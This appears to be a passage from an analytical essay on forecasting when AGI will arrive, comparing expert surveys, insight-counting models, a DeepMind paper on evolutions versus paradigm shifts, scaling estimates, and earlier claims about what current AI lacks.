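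Because this milestone requires an AI to beat excellent professionals in every occupation, one that did so in 99 of 100 would not meet it, and the date depends on whichever occupation proves hardest. A primitive general intelligence could exist decades earlier, so these forecasts are compatible with expecting one soon. They are much harder to reconcile with Hassabis's estimate of two to three years, because his definition is at least as strict in most respects.

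Both surveys also came before the models of autumn 2026, so their respondents had not seen GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games or the major mathematical proofs that AI systems produced that autumn. Some would probably give earlier dates now, but nobody has surveyed them again.

### Models that count insights

In 2018 the Median Group, a small research organization, tried to use a count of advances to forecast when AGI would arrive. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* describes the central assumption that progress comes from accumulating insights, defined as advances in understanding that improve what a system can do without using more resources. This definition is meant to exclude gains from larger computers. The model estimates the rate of new insights from a dated list of past ones, then combines that rate with an assumption about how many AGI will require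 in total.

The last assumption is the weak point, because no data can supply it. A simple rule illustrates the problem. Suppose n insights so far have not been enough, and nothing else is known about the total. One could then set the chance that k more will be enough at:

P = k / (n + k)

If a historian lists 100 insights over 70 years, the chance that two more will suffice is 2/102, or about 2%. If another historian counts only the five largest insights over the same period, the chance is 2/7, or about 29%, and the estimates differ only because the historians chose different insights to count.

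Both historians still get the same forecast of the date, however. The second historian's two insights take 28 years at the past rate. The first historian expects 40 insights in that time, and 40/140 is also 29%. If the rate is steady, the number of insights cancels out of the formula, leaving only the number of years. Under this rule, counting insights therefore adds no evidence about AI beyond the fact that people have been trying for 70 years.

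A more detailed model can avoid this by letting the rate change or by giving insights different weights, but both require knowing which insights mattered, which is hardest to judge for recent ones. In 2018, when the transformer was a year old, a forecaster could not have known how much it would matter. The separation of ideas from computing is also doubtful, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing.

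Nor can a model of this kind test whether AGI requires new insights at all, because it assumes so from the start.

### DeepMind's distinction between evolutions and paradigm shifts

Genewein and colleagues discuss whether the current approach can lead to AGI, but they don't estimate how many advances remain. Their paper is mainly about what might happen after AGI. They define AGI as roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. Hassabis, who runs the company where they work, requires far more.

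Genewein and colleagues call a change an evolution if many researchers are already working on it with the largest models. Examples include continual learning, longer or unlimited context, and reliable decisions in interactive environments, and they think AGI will need some of these. A paradigm shift is a larger break, such as a completely new architecture, a new way of optimizing networks, or pretraining by reinforcement learning. They consider such shifts almost impossible to predict and expect them mostly if the current approach reaches its limits.

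Scaling is easier to forecast because there are past data to extrapolate. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware delivers 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms need a third as much computing for the same result. Together, these multiply effective computing by 11.25 per year, which they round down to ten. They leave open how much this increase improves AI systems' abilities.

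Reinforcement learning has already changed a great deal without counting as a paradigm shift. According to the paper, the training stages after pretraining have started to use as much computing as pretraining, or more, over the past year, and they often consist of artificial reinforcement learning tasks. Earlier, DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning used only a small fraction as much computing as its pretraining.

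Some weaknesses might not be fixable by training on collected data, but more reinforcement learning could fix at least one of them without a new paradigm. This weakness arises when a model learns to act from records of other people's actions. Suppose a recorded driver brakes after seeing ice that the camera doesn't show. The model learns to associate braking with ice, so when it later brakes for another reason, it may infer that the road is icy, although its own braking is no evidence of ice. Practice can correct this by training the model on the results of its own actions.

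Genewein and colleagues also discuss an "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis of their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Current models learn concepts that people have already put into words, and may be unable to form new ones from raw observations. The researchers imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly unlikely that this model could arrive at general relativity.

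Hassabis's Einstein test is a milder version of this experiment. Developers would train a system on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be strong evidence against the barrier, but failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text existed in 1911 and the system might fail for lack of data.

### What counts as one advance

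Hassabis and his company's researchers agree that continual learning is missing. Hassabis lists it among possible big breakthroughs, while Genewein and colleagues classify it as an evolution of the current approach. People at the same company who agree on what is missing can therefore still differ on how many advances remain.

Estimates of the transformer's gain in efficiency by Ho and colleagues and by Gundlach and colleagues differ by a factor of about 50, so it isn't clear how large "one or two more transformer-level breakthroughs" would have to be. Researchers also disagree about whether big advances have mattered most. Genewein and colleagues attribute past gains in efficiency largely to many small improvements, whereas Gundlach and colleagues trace most of those gains to two large changes.

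People usually recognize a breakthrough only afterward. "Attention Is All You Need" tested the transformer mainly on translation. Reinforcement learning for reasoning used a policy gradient method descended from REINFORCE, which was 32 years old when o1 came out. Google DeepMind is now reconsidering AlphaGo's tree search for use with large language models, according to the Chinese summary of Hassabis's interviews. If that produces a major improvement, people will disagree about whether it counts as a breakthrough, because the method dates from 2016 or earlier.

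Those who make these estimates often have a stake in the answer. Amodei and Altman raise money on the expectation that powerful AI is near. Sutskever, Sutton and LeCun have founded companies that depend on current methods missing something important. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that his company's large research staff lets it pursue scaling and new ideas at once, which is also the strategy that makes sense if his estimate is right. Many academics do research that would matter less if scaling were enough. These stakes don't show that anyone is wrong, and people may have chosen their employers because of what they already believed. But they are a reason to prefer specific claims that others can check.

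### Earlier lists of what was missing

When ARC Prize launched in June 2024, it said that progress toward AGI had stalled and that new ideas were needed. Six months later, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC Prize's puzzles. ARC Prize was right that larger pretrained models alone would not solve the puzzles, but wrong that progress had stalled. o3 was the new idea it had asked for only if training a model to reason at length counts as one.

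Karpathy's October 2025 account became outdated even faster in one respect. He had just written a small chatbot program, nanochat, and told Patel that coding agents had been of little use because the code was too unusual. In January 2026 he wrote that he had gone from doing about 80% of his programming by hand in November to leaving about 80% of it to agents in December. No company announced a new architecture that would explain this, so better training and harnesses are more likely causes. Computer use, also on his list, has improved greatly since then, as the results on freelance projects suggest, but continual learning has improved much less.

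Progress has been mixed on the missing capabilities Hassabis listed in January 2025, which were reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory, consistency, and the ability to invent hypotheses instead of just proving existing ones. A year later he asked more narrowly for better long-term reasoning. A harness that stored GPT-6 Astra's reasoning removed most of the model's difficulty with memory in short games, but agents given a series of related tasks have gained only about a quarter of the possible benefit from experience.

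Invention is the hardest item to judge. Genewein and colleagues list some of the problems on which AI has made progress in 2026, including the Navier–Stokes problem and the Exponential Time Hypothesis. These results are far beyond what most people expected at the start of the year. But people posed all of those problems, and Hassabis had already said in January that he wants a system that thinks of the important question itself, and that solving existing problems, however many, would not satisfy him.
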